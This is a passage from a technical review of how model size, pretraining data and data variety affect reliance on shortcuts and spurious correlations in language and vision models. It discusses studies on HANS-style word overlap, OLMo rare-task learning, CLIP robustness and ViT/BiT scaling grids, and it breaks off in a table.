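Larger models were less affected by misleading statements but copied random words more. In Cerebras-GPT, the boost that a misleading statement gave the false answer fell from 9.69 at 111 million parameters to 2.30 at 13 billion, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at matching patterns in the context and at rejecting content that conflicts with what they learned in training. This would explain the difference, since a random word creates no such conflict.

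The exponents have the same signs in Pythia as in Cerebras-GPT, so growing the training text along with the model did not create those signs. All four are closer to zero in Pythia, as one would expect if the extra text strengthened the trends in Cerebras-GPT. A tenfold increase in parameters roughly halves the effect of a false statement in both families, to 47% of its size in Cerebras-GPT and 55% in Pythia. The difference between the families isn't firmly established, because three of Pythia's four exponents lie inside the 95% confidence intervals for Cerebras-GPT and the Pythia models cover a narrower range of sizes.

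The measure may also change with model size. In Cerebras-GPT, the raw score of the correct answer without any context grows with parameter count at an exponent of about 0.13. The rise of 0.09 for unrelated sentences could therefore reflect a general increase in scores. The rise for random words is steeper and harder to explain that way.

### Word overlap after fine-tuning

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, tested reliance on the word-overlap rule that HANS exposes. They fine-tuned three families of pretrained language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) on MultiNLI and two other tasks. They trained each model six times with different random seeds and reported the median. They measured reliance as accuracy on test pairs where the overlap rule gives the right answer minus accuracy on pairs where it gives the wrong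 one.

The large versions have about 355 million parameters and the base versions about 110 million. The last column below is the average of the two accuracies, which is close to overall accuracy because half the pairs fit the rule.

| Model | Passes over MultiNLI | Rule right | Rule wrong | Reliance score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 | about 50% |
| BERT large | 1 | 91.1% | 27.6% | 63.5 | about 59% |
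| BERT base | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 | about 53% |
| BERT large | 6 | 82.6% | 68.0% | 14.6 | about 75% |
| RoBERTa base | 1 | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 | about 55% |
| RoBERTa large | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 | about 91% |
| RoBERTa base | 6 | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 | about 87% |
| RoBERTa large | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 4.2 | about 96% |

In all four comparisons of a base model with a large one, the large model relied less on overlap. This difference was barely visible in ordinary validation accuracy. After one pass, RoBERTa large scored only 1.9 points higher than RoBERTa base on the standard test, but its reliance score was 71 points lower.

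Longer fine-tuning also lowered the reliance score, but the score makes BERT base look better than it is. Going from one pass to six cut BERT base's score from 93.7 to 18.5 but raised its average accuracy only from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 53%. The model had mostly stopped using the overlap rule without learning what to use instead. BERT large averaged about 75% after six passes, so the benefit of size was much larger than the four-point difference in reliance scores suggests.

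The advantage of size was less consistent in other comparisons. After one pass, BERT base relied on overlap more than a medium-sized version with less than half as many parameters. Bandel and colleagues also tested whether models can tell paraphrases from sentences that merely share words. After six passes, RoBERTa large had a slightly worse reliance score on this test than RoBERTa base (70.9 against 68.2), although it was more accurate on both kinds of pair. The best model on the test was right only 56.6% of the time.

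These comparisons isolate the effect of parameter count only if all sizes in a family were pretrained on the same text, and Bandel and colleagues do not discuss whether they were. ELECTRA's sizes probably were not. *Emotion Detection with Transformers* (2024) describes ELECTRA as trained on the same data as BERT, 3.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and a collection of books, but *Commonsense knowledge adversarial dataset that challenges ELECTRA* (2020) reports that the large version was trained on the data used for another model, XLNet. On a third task, which asks whether a passage answers a question, ELECTRA's reliance score fell from 57.1 for the small version to 35.9 for the middle one and 18.8 for the large one. Some of that improvement may come from the difference in training text. BERT's base and large versions probably did share a corpus, so the BERT results are better evidence about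 size.

Bandel and colleagues suspected that the advantage was already there before fine-tuning. To check, they took 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles and used three sizes of GPT-2 to find the most and least probable fifth. They then measured the perplexity of BERT and RoBERTa on each group, where lower perplexity means better prediction. The large versions had 4% and 8% lower perplexity than the base versions on probable sentences, and 15% and 33% lower on improbable ones.

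This fits the idea that larger pretrained models are better at learning from rare material, including the few training pairs that break the overlap rule. But perplexity exaggerates the difference between the larger models' advantage on probable and improbable sentences, because it is the exponential of the loss. Measured as a share of the loss, the large BERT's advantage is about 4% on probable sentences and 7% on improbable ones, and RoBERTa's is about 10% and 15%. The models that were better at predicting unusual sentences also relied less on overlap, but the experiment doesn't link the two directly, since the same pattern would appear if the larger models were simply better at everything.

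### What only a larger model can learn

A small model might do badly on rare material because it needs more text, or because no amount of text would be enough. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang and colleagues define the difference with a loss formula of the same form as the one from Hoffmann and colleagues:

$$L(N, D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{0.46}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.51}}.$$

Call $L_C(N)$ the loss of a model that trained on the best amount of text for its compute budget, and $L_\infty(N)$ the loss of a model with unlimited text. Take a larger model with $N_l$ parameters and a smaller one with $N_s$. More data can close the gap between them if

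$$L_C(N_s) > L_C(N_l) > L_\infty(N_s).$$

The smaller model is worse when both train on their best budgets, but it would overtake the larger one with enough text. Closing the gap takes more parameters if

$$L_\infty(N_s) - L_C(N_l) > \epsilon$$

for some small margin $\epsilon$. Then the smaller model stays behind whatever it trains on.

The formula shows where the line falls. At the best split of a compute budget, the last two terms stand in a fixed ratio, as in the recipe of Hoffmann and colleagues:

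$$\frac{B}{D^{0.51}} = \frac{0.46}{0.51}\cdot\frac{A}{N^{0.46}} = 0.90\,\frac{A}{N^{0.46}}.$$

The avoidable loss is the sum of the two terms, or $1.90\,A/N^{0.46}$. With unlimited text, the smaller model's avoidable loss is $A/N_s^{0.46}$. The two are equal when

$$\frac{N_l}{N_s} = 1.90^{1/0.46} \approx 4.$$

A model with 2.5 billion parameters and unlimited text could therefore match one with 10 billion parameters and the best amount of text, but a model with 1 billion parameters could not, even with unlimited text.

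The exponents need checking, because Huang and colleagues also state that the compute-optimal loss falls as $N^{-0.34}$. Their own formula gives $N^{-0.46}$, the same exponent as with unlimited text, or $C^{-0.24}$ in terms of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted 0.34 as the exponent for parameter count, and in their formula the best model size grows with compute as $C^{0.45}$, which is close to 0.46. Huang and colleagues may have mixed up the two kinds of exponent.

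The argument still holds despite the mistake, but the limit on the smaller model's size changes. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens, it can be about ten times smaller than the larger model instead of four times. Both figures assume that the power law holds for unlimited text, and Huang and colleagues caution that it may not.

### Rare tasks in the training text

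An average loss doesn't show what the smaller model fails to learn. Huang and colleagues first studied this in a simplified network that learns many regression tasks at once. They proved that a network with room for $N$ features keeps the ones with the highest value of

$$\text{frequency of the task} \times \text{importance of the feature within the task}.$$

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the examples and another 5%, and the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by frequency, the common task's first four features have importance 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's first feature has importance 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns only the common task's features, while one with room for five also learns the rare task's most important feature.

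They then trained five OLMo models, an open family of language models, with roughly 4 million to 4 billion parameters. All the models trained on the same text in the same order, up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted two invented tasks into this text. They picked 100 ordinary words at random and gave each a hidden number from 0 to 99. Each example of the comparison task was two of these words followed by a third that indicated whether the first word's number was smaller. The other task was addition, with the sum wrapping round at 100. They held back half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task to test whether a model had learned the hidden order or just memorised examples.

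The frequency of the tasks ranged from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models did. They also answered the held-out examples correctly, so memorising alone could not explain their success. A general shortage of text can't explain why the small models failed at low frequencies, because at 210 billion training tokens the smallest model had about 30,000 tokens per parameter and the largest had about 45.

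Huang and colleagues propose that small models learn something from a rare example but lose it before the next one arrives, because training on common text overwrites it. They tested this by holding the total number of task examples constant and changing only their spacing. They inserted one example in every batch, ten examples every ten batches, and so on up to 100 examples every 100 batches. Wider spacing left the models with a higher loss on the task. When examples arrived in groups of 100, larger models also retained more of what they learned from one group until the next.

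Measurements of the weight updates support this explanation. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often changed the weights involved in the comparison task along the same line as updates from the task itself. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of update were almost independent.

The inserted tasks are not shortcuts, because no easy feature could predict the answer in place of the hidden numbers, and ordinary text doesn't train the models to prefer a wrong rule. Training works more strongly against learning an exception to a shortcut, because many other examples push the network towards the opposite answer on similar inputs.

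Even so, the same overwriting may affect rare exceptions. MultiNLI has 261 exceptions to the overlap rule among 392,702 training examples. Bandel and colleagues used batches of 32, so an exception appeared on average once every 47 batches, with about eight examples that support the rule between one exception and the next. A small model might lose most of what it learned from one exception before seeing the next, which would help explain why larger models relied on overlap less. The OLMo results are not direct evidence for this, since fine-tuning batches are far smaller and the tasks are different.

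Better retention could also have the opposite effect. A larger model may memorise each exception as an isolated fact and still use the shortcut for everything else, as the large models did in the 2020 reweighting experiments. To test this, a researcher could add a shortcut to the same design, such as a marker word that usually signals the right answer to the comparison task. The researcher could then vary the frequency of the exceptions and check whether larger models ignored the marker on new examples or had only memorised the exceptions seen in training.

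Huang and colleagues point out that raising a task's frequency might be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model. In Pythia, the effect of frequency also depended on model size. After 65,000 steps, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on questions whose key terms were common in the training text, while smaller models mostly didn't. The smaller models' low accuracy may explain part of this difference, because a model that gets most questions wrong can't show much of a link between accuracy and frequency.

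### Shrinking a trained model

A researcher can also shrink a large model to change its parameter count without training on new text. Pruning deletes some of the model's weights. Distillation trains a smaller network, the student, to reproduce the large model's output probabilities. Both seem to allow a clean comparison of sizes because the large and small models come from the same corpus.

A small model trained on a large model's outputs inherits what the large model learned. Suppose the large model gives a 90% probability that "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". A small model that trains on this probability learns about an exception to the rule that word overlap implies entailment. If the large model wrongly gave 90% to entailment, the small model would learn the shortcut instead. Either way, the small model's training data include the large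 model's answers, so the two models are no longer trained on the same data.

*Well-Read Students Learn Better* (Turc, Chang and colleagues, 2019) reports evidence of this kind of inheritance in ordinary accuracy. The study pretrained small versions of BERT and then distilled larger fine-tuned models into them. The benefits of the two steps added up even when both used the same text, so the small models learned something from the larger models' answers that they had not learned from the text alone.

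Pruning has a related problem, because a pruned network starts from weights learned in training a larger network and may keep a solution that a small network would never reach if trained from scratch. If the deleted weights happened to store information about rare exceptions, the pruned model would also rely on the shortcut more, and the result would reflect the pruning method as much as the number of weights left.

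Shrinking a model answers the narrower question of whether a small network can represent a solution that avoids the shortcut. A researcher could compare a large model, a student distilled from it, and a network of the student's size trained from scratch on the original text. If only the network trained from scratch used the shortcut, lack of capacity could not be the reason. Size would instead affect what the network learns from a given mixture of examples, which is also how Huang and colleagues explain why their small models fail on rare tasks.

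## Changing the amount, source and variety of data at one model size

A data sweep changes the training data while keeping the network's architecture and number of weights fixed. Researchers can collect more data of the same kind, switch to data from another source, or make the data more varied without increasing the number of examples. Published results differ on which of these changes reduces shortcut reliance, partly because the experiments on "diversity" varied quite different things.

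### What volume preserves

A bird classifier might be trained on 1,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, in which the background matches the bird 95% of the time. Researchers could collect ten times as many photographs in the same places, or the same number in places where each kind of bird appears equally often against each background.

| Training set | Background matches | Background conflicts | Share of exceptions | Evidence from the background (log-odds) |
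|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, same places | 950 | 50 | 5% | 2.94 ± 0.15 |
| 10,000, same places | 9,500 | 500 | 5% | 2.94 ± 0.05 |
| 1,000, mixed places | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0 ± 0.06 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. With ten times as many pictures from the same places, a classifier can estimate more precisely how useful the background is as a clue, but the background is no more or less useful than before.

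More pictures can still help by making the classifier more accurate at judging the bird's shape. An ideal classifier with two independent clues adds their log-odds. Suppose it classifies the shape correctly 80% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.39. For a gull in a forest, the shape adds 1.39 towards "waterbird" and the background subtracts 2.94, so the classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of only 17%. If ten times as many pictures raise its accuracy on shape to 98%, which gives log-odds of 3.89, the probability rises to 72% and the classifier labels the gull correctly.

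More data of the same kind therefore fixes the mistake only when the classifier can identify the bird from its appearance more accurately than the background predicts it, which here means more than 95% of the time. With the mixed collection, the background does not help predict the bird, so identifying it correctly from its appearance 80% of the time is enough. A real network may not weigh the clues this well, and it can also memorise the exceptions, as the large models did in the 2020 reweighting experiments.

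### Varying combinations separately from volume

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports simulations that varied one property of artificial data at a time and measured how accurately a method picked out the right features. Raising the data's diversity score from 0.1 to 0.6 increased average accuracy over ten runs from 20% to 100%, the largest gain from any property. Increasing the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 also helped, but added little once diversity was high. This ranking depends on the ranges tested, since a sixfold rise in diversity score is not comparable to a tenfold rise in the number of examples.

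Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, ran a similar test on images, training a ResNet-50 from scratch. Each picture shows one object with two labelled properties, such as colour and shape, and each property has n possible values. The network trains on a subset of the n² combinations, with each value appearing in k of them, and is tested on recognising both properties in the remaining combinations. With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, it trains on 8 of the 16 combinations and is tested on the other 8.

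The number k also determines how strong a shortcut is. If k is 1, every red object might be a square, so the shape can be identified from colour alone. If k is 2 and the combinations are equally common, guessing the shape from the colour is right half the time. When every colour appears equally often with every shape, colour carries no information about shape.

Adding more values and more combinations improved accuracy on new combinations, but adding more pictures of the same combinations did not. Extra combinations usually come with extra pictures, but the number of pictures is unlikely to explain the gain, because extra pictures alone did not help.

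Uselis and colleagues also looked at how the network represented the objects. With little variety it used spurious features. With much more, the numbers it computed for an object came close to a sum of one part for the colour and one for the shape. A network with that structure can work out a combination it has never seen:

$$u(\text{red triangle}) = u(\text{red circle}) - u(\text{blue circle}) + u(\text{blue triangle}).$$

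They proved that two combinations per value are enough to get every unseen combination right if a network already has the additive structure. But the networks acquired that structure only when the training data were far more varied, so the proof doesn't mean that two combinations per value are enough for training.

The conditions favored the network, since each picture showed one object and the best checkpoint was chosen by its score on the test itself. Real datasets are missing many more combinations. Uselis and colleagues counted adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, which has 400 million captioned pictures, and found that most pairs never occur. Plausible ones such as "tiny seat" are rare or missing.

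More exceptions can also reduce accuracy on ordinary examples. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two published image-text models, of 7 and 11 billion parameters, on sets in which researchers replaced anywhere from none to all of the examples built around spurious correlations with ordinary ones. As the share of spurious examples rose, accuracy improved on types of spurious correlation absent from fine-tuning but fell on ordinary examples. The models may have learned a new shortcut, such as avoiding the obvious answer. The number of spurious types rose along with the share of spurious examples, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

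Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that balancing can remove every shortcut. In their example, a training set of four phrases labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, so no single word is a shortcut. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the pairs as well would put every phrase under both labels and leave nothing to learn. They add that some correlations are useful defaults, such as the expectation that people like receiving gifts. These arguments limit what a general increase in variety can achieve, but they don't count against balancing one known shortcut, such as the background in Waterbirds.

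### Pretraining for a wildlife classifier

In the wildlife-camera experiments of Ramanujan and colleagues, the variety of the pretraining data made almost no difference to scores. Only the pretraining data changed, and the fine-tuning data were always the same 129,809 photographs of 182 species. The scores were macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms for each species, then averages across species so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

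For each pretraining dataset, the researchers trained the same range of standard networks and plotted their scores on new cameras against their scores on familiar ones. A higher line through these points means greater effective robustness. The design therefore holds a set of architectures fixed, rather than a single network.

| Change to the pretraining data | What stayed the same | Effect on robustness |
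|---|---|---|
| Fewer pictures, down to 5,000 | 1,000 classes, 90 passes | Fell with size; 25,000 pictures still gave a clear benefit, 5,000 gave none |
| ImageNet's 1,000 labels merged into 232, 85, 37, 17 or 5 | The pictures | Small drop at 232 and another at 17; still a benefit at 5 |
| Four times as many classes, with a quarter of the pictures in each | 60,000 or 300,000 pictures | None |
| 4, 8 or 12 subclasses (such as breeds) within each of 16 broad classes | Labels and number of pictures | None |
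| Only animals or only objects | About 600,000 pictures | None |
| ImageNet, a nature-photograph collection or computer-generated photographs | 150,000 pictures | None, though pictures of fractals did clearly worse |

Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that the quantity of pretraining data matters most. But every network made 90 passes over its pretraining set, so the runs on 5,000 pictures processed 450,000 in total and the runs on all of ImageNet processed 115 million. The gain could have come from the larger dataset or from the 256 times greater compute. The comparisons of classes and subclasses don't have this problem, because the number of pictures stayed the same.

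The null results on variety apply only to pretraining data. The likely shortcut is the fixed scenery around each camera. The fine-tuning photographs linked that scenery with the animals, and they never changed. Adding dog breeds to the pretraining data doesn't alter that link. Uselis and colleagues varied the combinations that created the shortcut, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

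The ranking of the changes also depends on the test. In most of Ramanujan and colleagues' comparisons between pairs of image styles, pretraining didn't raise the line. It did when they fine-tuned on infographics and tested on sketches, but merging ImageNet's labels into 232 removed the whole benefit. Subsets of 25,000 to 150,000 pictures were about equally useful, and all fell well short of the full ImageNet.

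### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP drew attention because it lost only about 6 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, where most ImageNet models lose 12. Because CLIP differed from those models in several ways at once, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco et al., 2022) lists five possible causes of the smaller drop: the size of the training set (400 million pictures), the kind of pictures in it, the captions used in training, the captions used as prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss, which trains a network to match each picture with its own caption.

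To test whether captions explain the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP, one study recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. It then trained a ResNet-50 on these photographs twice, once with the captions and once with ordinary class labels. When accuracy on shifted test sets was plotted against ordinary accuracy, both versions fell on roughly the same line, far below CLIP. Both versions used the same photographs, so captions alone did not create CLIP's robustness.

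They also ran the reverse experiment on the YFCC photographs, where CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They pretrained a vision transformer on 14.8 million pictures without any text, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name, using that class as the label. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% across the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model of the same size. The two models had similar effective robustness.

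Over a hundred variations of the prompts changed effective robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet pictures gave little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation was the kind of pictures in the training data, and Fang and colleagues concluded that a more diverse training distribution explains almost all of CLIP's robustness.

The paired comparisons are strong evidence about captions. The evidence about volume is weaker, since Fang and colleagues relied on earlier studies in which training on random subsets changed accuracy but not effective robustness. Those studies varied volume within one distribution and over a different range from the one between ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures and CLIP's 400 million. Calling YFCC "more diverse" is also an interpretation, since it differs from ImageNet in many ways and nobody measured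 its variety. Part of the advantage may also come from the way effective robustness is measured, since most of the advantage disappeared when Shi and colleagues added an ordinary test drawn from YFCC.

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the idea of diversity more directly in *Quality Not Quantity*. They trained CLIP models, all with a ResNet-50 image network, on six web sources of 5 to 15 million captioned pictures each. No source was best on every test. Pictures from the stock-photo site Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and pictures from Reddit gave the most robustness to unusual backgrounds and viewpoints.

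A model trained on 7.5 million YFCC pictures and 7.5 million LAION pictures fell on a line between those of models trained on 15 million of either, so combining the sources did not combine their strengths. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's. Using all 30 million pictures, which doubled the volume but kept the same mix, left the line and therefore effective robustness nearly unchanged.

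A simplified model explains why. Each dataset has a direction θ along which its two classes differ, and a linear classifier learns the direction of its training data. The line relating shifted to ordinary accuracy (on a transformed scale much like log-odds) then has the slope

$$\frac{\cos(\theta_{\text{shifted}}, \theta_{\text{train}})\,\rho_{\text{shifted}}}{\cos(\theta_{\text{ordinary}}, \theta_{\text{train}})\,\rho_{\text{ordinary}}},$$

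where ρ measures how clearly the classes separate in each test. A slope nearer 1 means more robustness. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose that ρ is the same in both tests, with the ordinary test at 0° and the shifted test at 60°. A source at 0° gives a slope of cos 60°/cos 0° = 0.50. A source at 20° gives cos 40°/cos 20° = 0.82. An equal mixture of the two is at 10° and gives 0.65, so it does better than the first source but worse than the second.

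Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend using more pictures from the best sources instead of sampling from all of them. A linear classifier has only one direction, though, so the formula can't describe a network that learns separate rules for photographs and sketches. Experiments with one size of ResNet can't show whether a much larger network could keep the strengths of both sources.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ramanujan and colleagues, who found that quantity matters and the source mostly doesn't. Fine-tuning probably explains the disagreement about sources. After fine-tuning on the wildlife photographs, CLIP models pretrained on YFCC, on LAION and on OpenAI's 400 million pictures all fell on the ImageNet line. The disagreement about quantity may come from the range of dataset sizes, because Ramanujan and colleagues saw the effect below 1.3 million pictures. When they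 trained CLIP models on 10, 50 and 100 million LAION pictures and tested them zero-shot, quantity made no clear difference either.

### Surface features and grammar in language models

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, asked how much text a language model needs before it relies more on grammar than on superficial clues. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, keeping the proportions of Wikipedia and self-published books roughly constant. They also included the published RoBERTa base, trained on roughly 30 billion words.

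They then fine-tuned each model on sentences for which a grammatical rule and a surface rule gave the same label. In one task, every sentence with its main verb in the "-ing" form also contained the word "the", and no other sentence did. In the test sentences the two rules gave different labels, so the model's answers showed which rule it had learned. Pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features gave 20 tasks. The score is a correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical rule, from −1 (always the surface rule) to 1 (always the grammatical rule).

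Warstadt and colleagues also trained the models on each feature alone. Nearly all of them could learn the grammatical features, though those pretrained on less than 100 million words did badly on two of the four. But when a grammatical rule and a surface rule both fitted the data, every model pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly chose the surface rule. Only RoBERTa base chose the grammatical rule regularly, though not always. So a model can need much more pretraining data to rely on the core feature than to represent it.

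To measure how strong the preference was, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the fine-tuning examples with exceptions to the surface rule.

| Pretraining text | Exceptions needed before grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | Not fully won over even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words (RoBERTa base) | Already partly won over at 0% |

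With 10,000 training examples, 0.1% is ten sentences. More pretraining data could therefore partly replace exceptions to the shortcut, and vice versa. This matches the bird example, in which better recognition of the core feature made up for a shortcut that stayed in the data.

For each amount of text in this sweep, Warstadt and colleagues tried several model sizes and kept the three models of one size that predicted text best. The models trained on 1 million words have 45 million parameters, and all the others have 125 million. Model size is therefore constant from 10 million to 1 billion words, but the smallest models could have failed partly because they have fewer parameters.

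Training length also differed. Under the training limits, the 1-billion-word models could process about 32 to 127 million text sequences, and the 10-million-word models 5 to 16 million. RoBERTa base also trained on news, web pages and stories, which the smaller collections lacked. The most striking result, a preference for grammar without exception, therefore came from a change in the amount of text, its sources and the compute together.

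### Shortcuts that pretraining adds

Data from another source can also strengthen a shortcut. In *MODELDIFF*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) compared ResNet-50 networks trained on Waterbirds from scratch with networks first pretrained on ImageNet. They trained many networks on random subsets of the training pictures and fitted a linear formula to the results to estimate how much each training picture influenced the prediction for each test picture. They then removed the influence that both kinds of network shared and looked for test pictures where the remainder was large. Yellow landbirds stood out for the networks trained from scratch, and landbirds with human faces in the background for the pretrained ones.

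They checked both suspicions by editing pictures. A yellow square raised the average confidence in "landbird" by 12% in the networks trained from scratch and lowered it by 4% in the pretrained ones. A human face raised it by 4% in the pretrained networks and lowered it by 1% in the others. So pretraining removed one shortcut and added a weaker one. The pretrained networks were also much more accurate (89.1% against 63.9%).

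ImageNet has no "landbird" label, so the link between faces and landbirds must have come from Waterbirds. Pretraining probably supplied the ability to recognise a face, which would be hard to learn from 4,795 pictures. If so, more pretraining data can make a network better at detecting both shortcuts and core features, and its reliance on shortcuts depends on which improves more.

### Fixed steps or fixed passes

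A data sweep can't change the amount of data alone, because adding examples requires either fewer passes over the data or more compute. In their check with CLIP models, Ramanujan and colleagues trained for the same length on every dataset. They report this length as 128 million steps, which almost certainly means 128 million pictures processed. The table shows two of those runs and a possible third. The last column assumes that 5% of the pictures break a shortcut.

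| Run | Different pictures | Passes | Pictures processed | Different exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 12.8 | 128 million | 500,000 |
| B | 100 million | 1.28 | 128 million | 5 million |
| C | 100 million | 12.8 | 1.28 billion | 5 million |

A and B use the same compute, and both networks process 6.4 million exceptions, counting repeats. In A each exception appears about 13 times, which gives the network more chance to memorise it. Comparing A with B therefore measures the effect of replacing repeats with new pictures. Comparing A with C measures the combined effect of ten times the data and ten times the compute, and comparing B with C measures the effect of training longer on the same pictures.

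The ImageNet sweep kept the number of passes fixed, like the comparison of A with C, and robustness rose with the amount of data. The CLIP check kept the number of pictures processed fixed, like the comparison of A with B, and robustness hardly changed. These results suggest that compute may have produced the gain in the ImageNet sweep, but the two experiments also differed in scale, training method and test. Pretraining on 25,000 ImageNet pictures for long enough to match the compute of the full set would test this explanation.

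Which of the two rules is right depends on the purpose. Someone with a fixed computing budget needs to compare A with B, while someone deciding whether to collect more data and pay for the extra training needs to compare A with C. The answer may also change with network size. Lovelace and colleagues found that larger language models overfit sooner on repeated text, so replacing repeats with fresh examples could help a large network more than a small one, and a sweep at one size can't detect that.

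## Crossing model size with training data

In a grid design, researchers train every model size on every dataset, so they can see whether the effect of model size depends on the data. Suppose a researcher trains two sizes on two datasets and gets these worst-group accuracies.

| | Small dataset | Large dataset | Gain from more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 62% | +2 |
| Large model | 50% | 80% | +30 |
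| Gain from size | −10 | +18 | |

A researcher who varied only model size on the small dataset would conclude that larger models rely on the shortcut more, while one who varied only the amount of data with the small model would conclude that extra data hardly matters. Neither conclusion holds once the other factor changes. A developer who scaled size and data together would see only the gain from 60% to 80% and could not tell how much of it came from each factor.

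The main effect of size is its average effect across the datasets, (−10 + 18)/2 = 4 points. The main effect of data is (2 + 30)/2 = 16 points. The interaction is the difference between the two size effects, 18 − (−10) = 28 points, which is also the difference between the two data effects. With an interaction this large, the main effects can be misleading, since extra size doesn't add 4 points on either dataset.

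A small interaction can depend on the scale used to measure accuracy. If a larger model raises accuracy from 50% to 60% on one dataset and from 90% to 94% on another, the gain is larger on the first in percentage points (10 against 4) but larger on the second in log-odds (0.55 against 0.41). If the gain changes sign between datasets, as in the table, it does so on either scale.

### Two ImageNets and several network designs

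Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, used published pretrained networks to cross model size with pretraining data. They took three sizes of vision transformer (ViT) and three sizes of BiT, a convolutional network based on the ResNet. Each network came in two versions, one pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the standard ImageNet set of 1.3 million pictures, and the other on ImageNet-21k, which has 12.8 million pictures in about 21,000 classes. They fine-tuned every network on Waterbirds with ordinary training. Pham and colleagues could not make this comparison because their size sweeps did not vary the pretraining data.

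| Network | Weights | Worst-group accuracy, ImageNet-1k | Worst-group accuracy, ImageNet-21k | Gain from more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT tiny | 5.6 million | 41.8% | 71.7% | +29.9 |
| ViT small | 21.8 million | 46.7% | 85.5% | +38.8 |
| ViT base | 86.1 million | 44.6% | 89.3% | +44.7 |
| BiT R50x1 | 23.5 million | 63.5% | 75.1% | +11.6 |
| BiT R101x1 | 42.5 million | 64.9% | 77.5% | +12.6 |
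| BiT R50x3 | 211 million | 60.3% | 80.5% | +20.2 |

Worst-group accuracy fell by 3.2 points from the smallest BiT to the largest with ImageNet-1k pretraining, but rose by 5.4 points with ImageNet-21k. Increasing the size of the transformers raised it by 2.8 points with ImageNet-1k and 17.6 points with ImageNet-21k.

In the transformer comparison, the gain of 30 to 45 points combines the effects of data and augmentation (random changes to the training pictures, such as crops and colour shifts). The ImageNet-1k versions are DeiT networks, which have the same design as ViT but were trained with different augmentation. The tiny ViT also hadn't fitted the Waterbirds training set, where its worst-group accuracy was only 81.6%. With ImageNet-21k, moving from the small to the base model gained only 3.8 points.

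The journal version of *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) replaced the ViT and DeiT pair with two transformers, DeiT-III and Swin, and a convolutional network, ConvNeXt, all of which had versions pretrained on each collection. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from the smallest to the largest network of each design.

| Design | Increase in weights | Gain from size, ImageNet-1k | Gain from size, ImageNet-21k | Interaction |
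|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT/DeiT (2022 version) | 15× | +2.8 | +17.6 | +14.8 |
| BiT | 9× | −3.2 | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 3× | +2.9 | +7.1 | +4.2 |
| DeiT-III | 4× | +4.5 | +6.3 | +1.8 |
| Swin | 3× | +11.0 | +9.0 | −2.0 |

The large interaction between model size and pretraining data for transformers in the 2022 version almost disappears with DeiT-III and reverses with Swin. More pretraining data helped every network in the study, but the evidence that it increases the benefit of model size is weak outside BiT and the flawed ViT comparison.

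The size of each main effect also depends on the range tested. For DeiT-III, moving to ImageNet-21k added about 12 points, and moving from the small to the base model added about 5. The first change increased the number of training images tenfold, while the second increased the number of parameters fourfold. Per doubling, the gains are about 3.6 points for data and 2.7 for model size. ImageNet-21k also has far more classes, so the data effect reflects diversity as well as quantity.

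On CelebA, these studies used grey hair as the label and gender as the shortcut, since 80% of the grey-haired people in the training pictures are men. Ghosal and colleagues report that the larger pretraining collection raised worst-group accuracy by 6 points for ViT base but only 1.5 for BiT R50x3. They conclude that transformers benefit more from extra pretraining data, but here too the augmentation differed in the ViT comparison. The journal version reports the same 1.5-point gain for BiT R50x3 and a 6.5-point gain for DeiT-III base. Results differ for the other two BiT networks, and their ImageNet-1k scores changed between versions.

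| BiT network | ImageNet-1k, 2022 version | ImageNet-1k, 2023 version | ImageNet-21k, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R50x1 | 90.9% | 83.1% | 87.7% |
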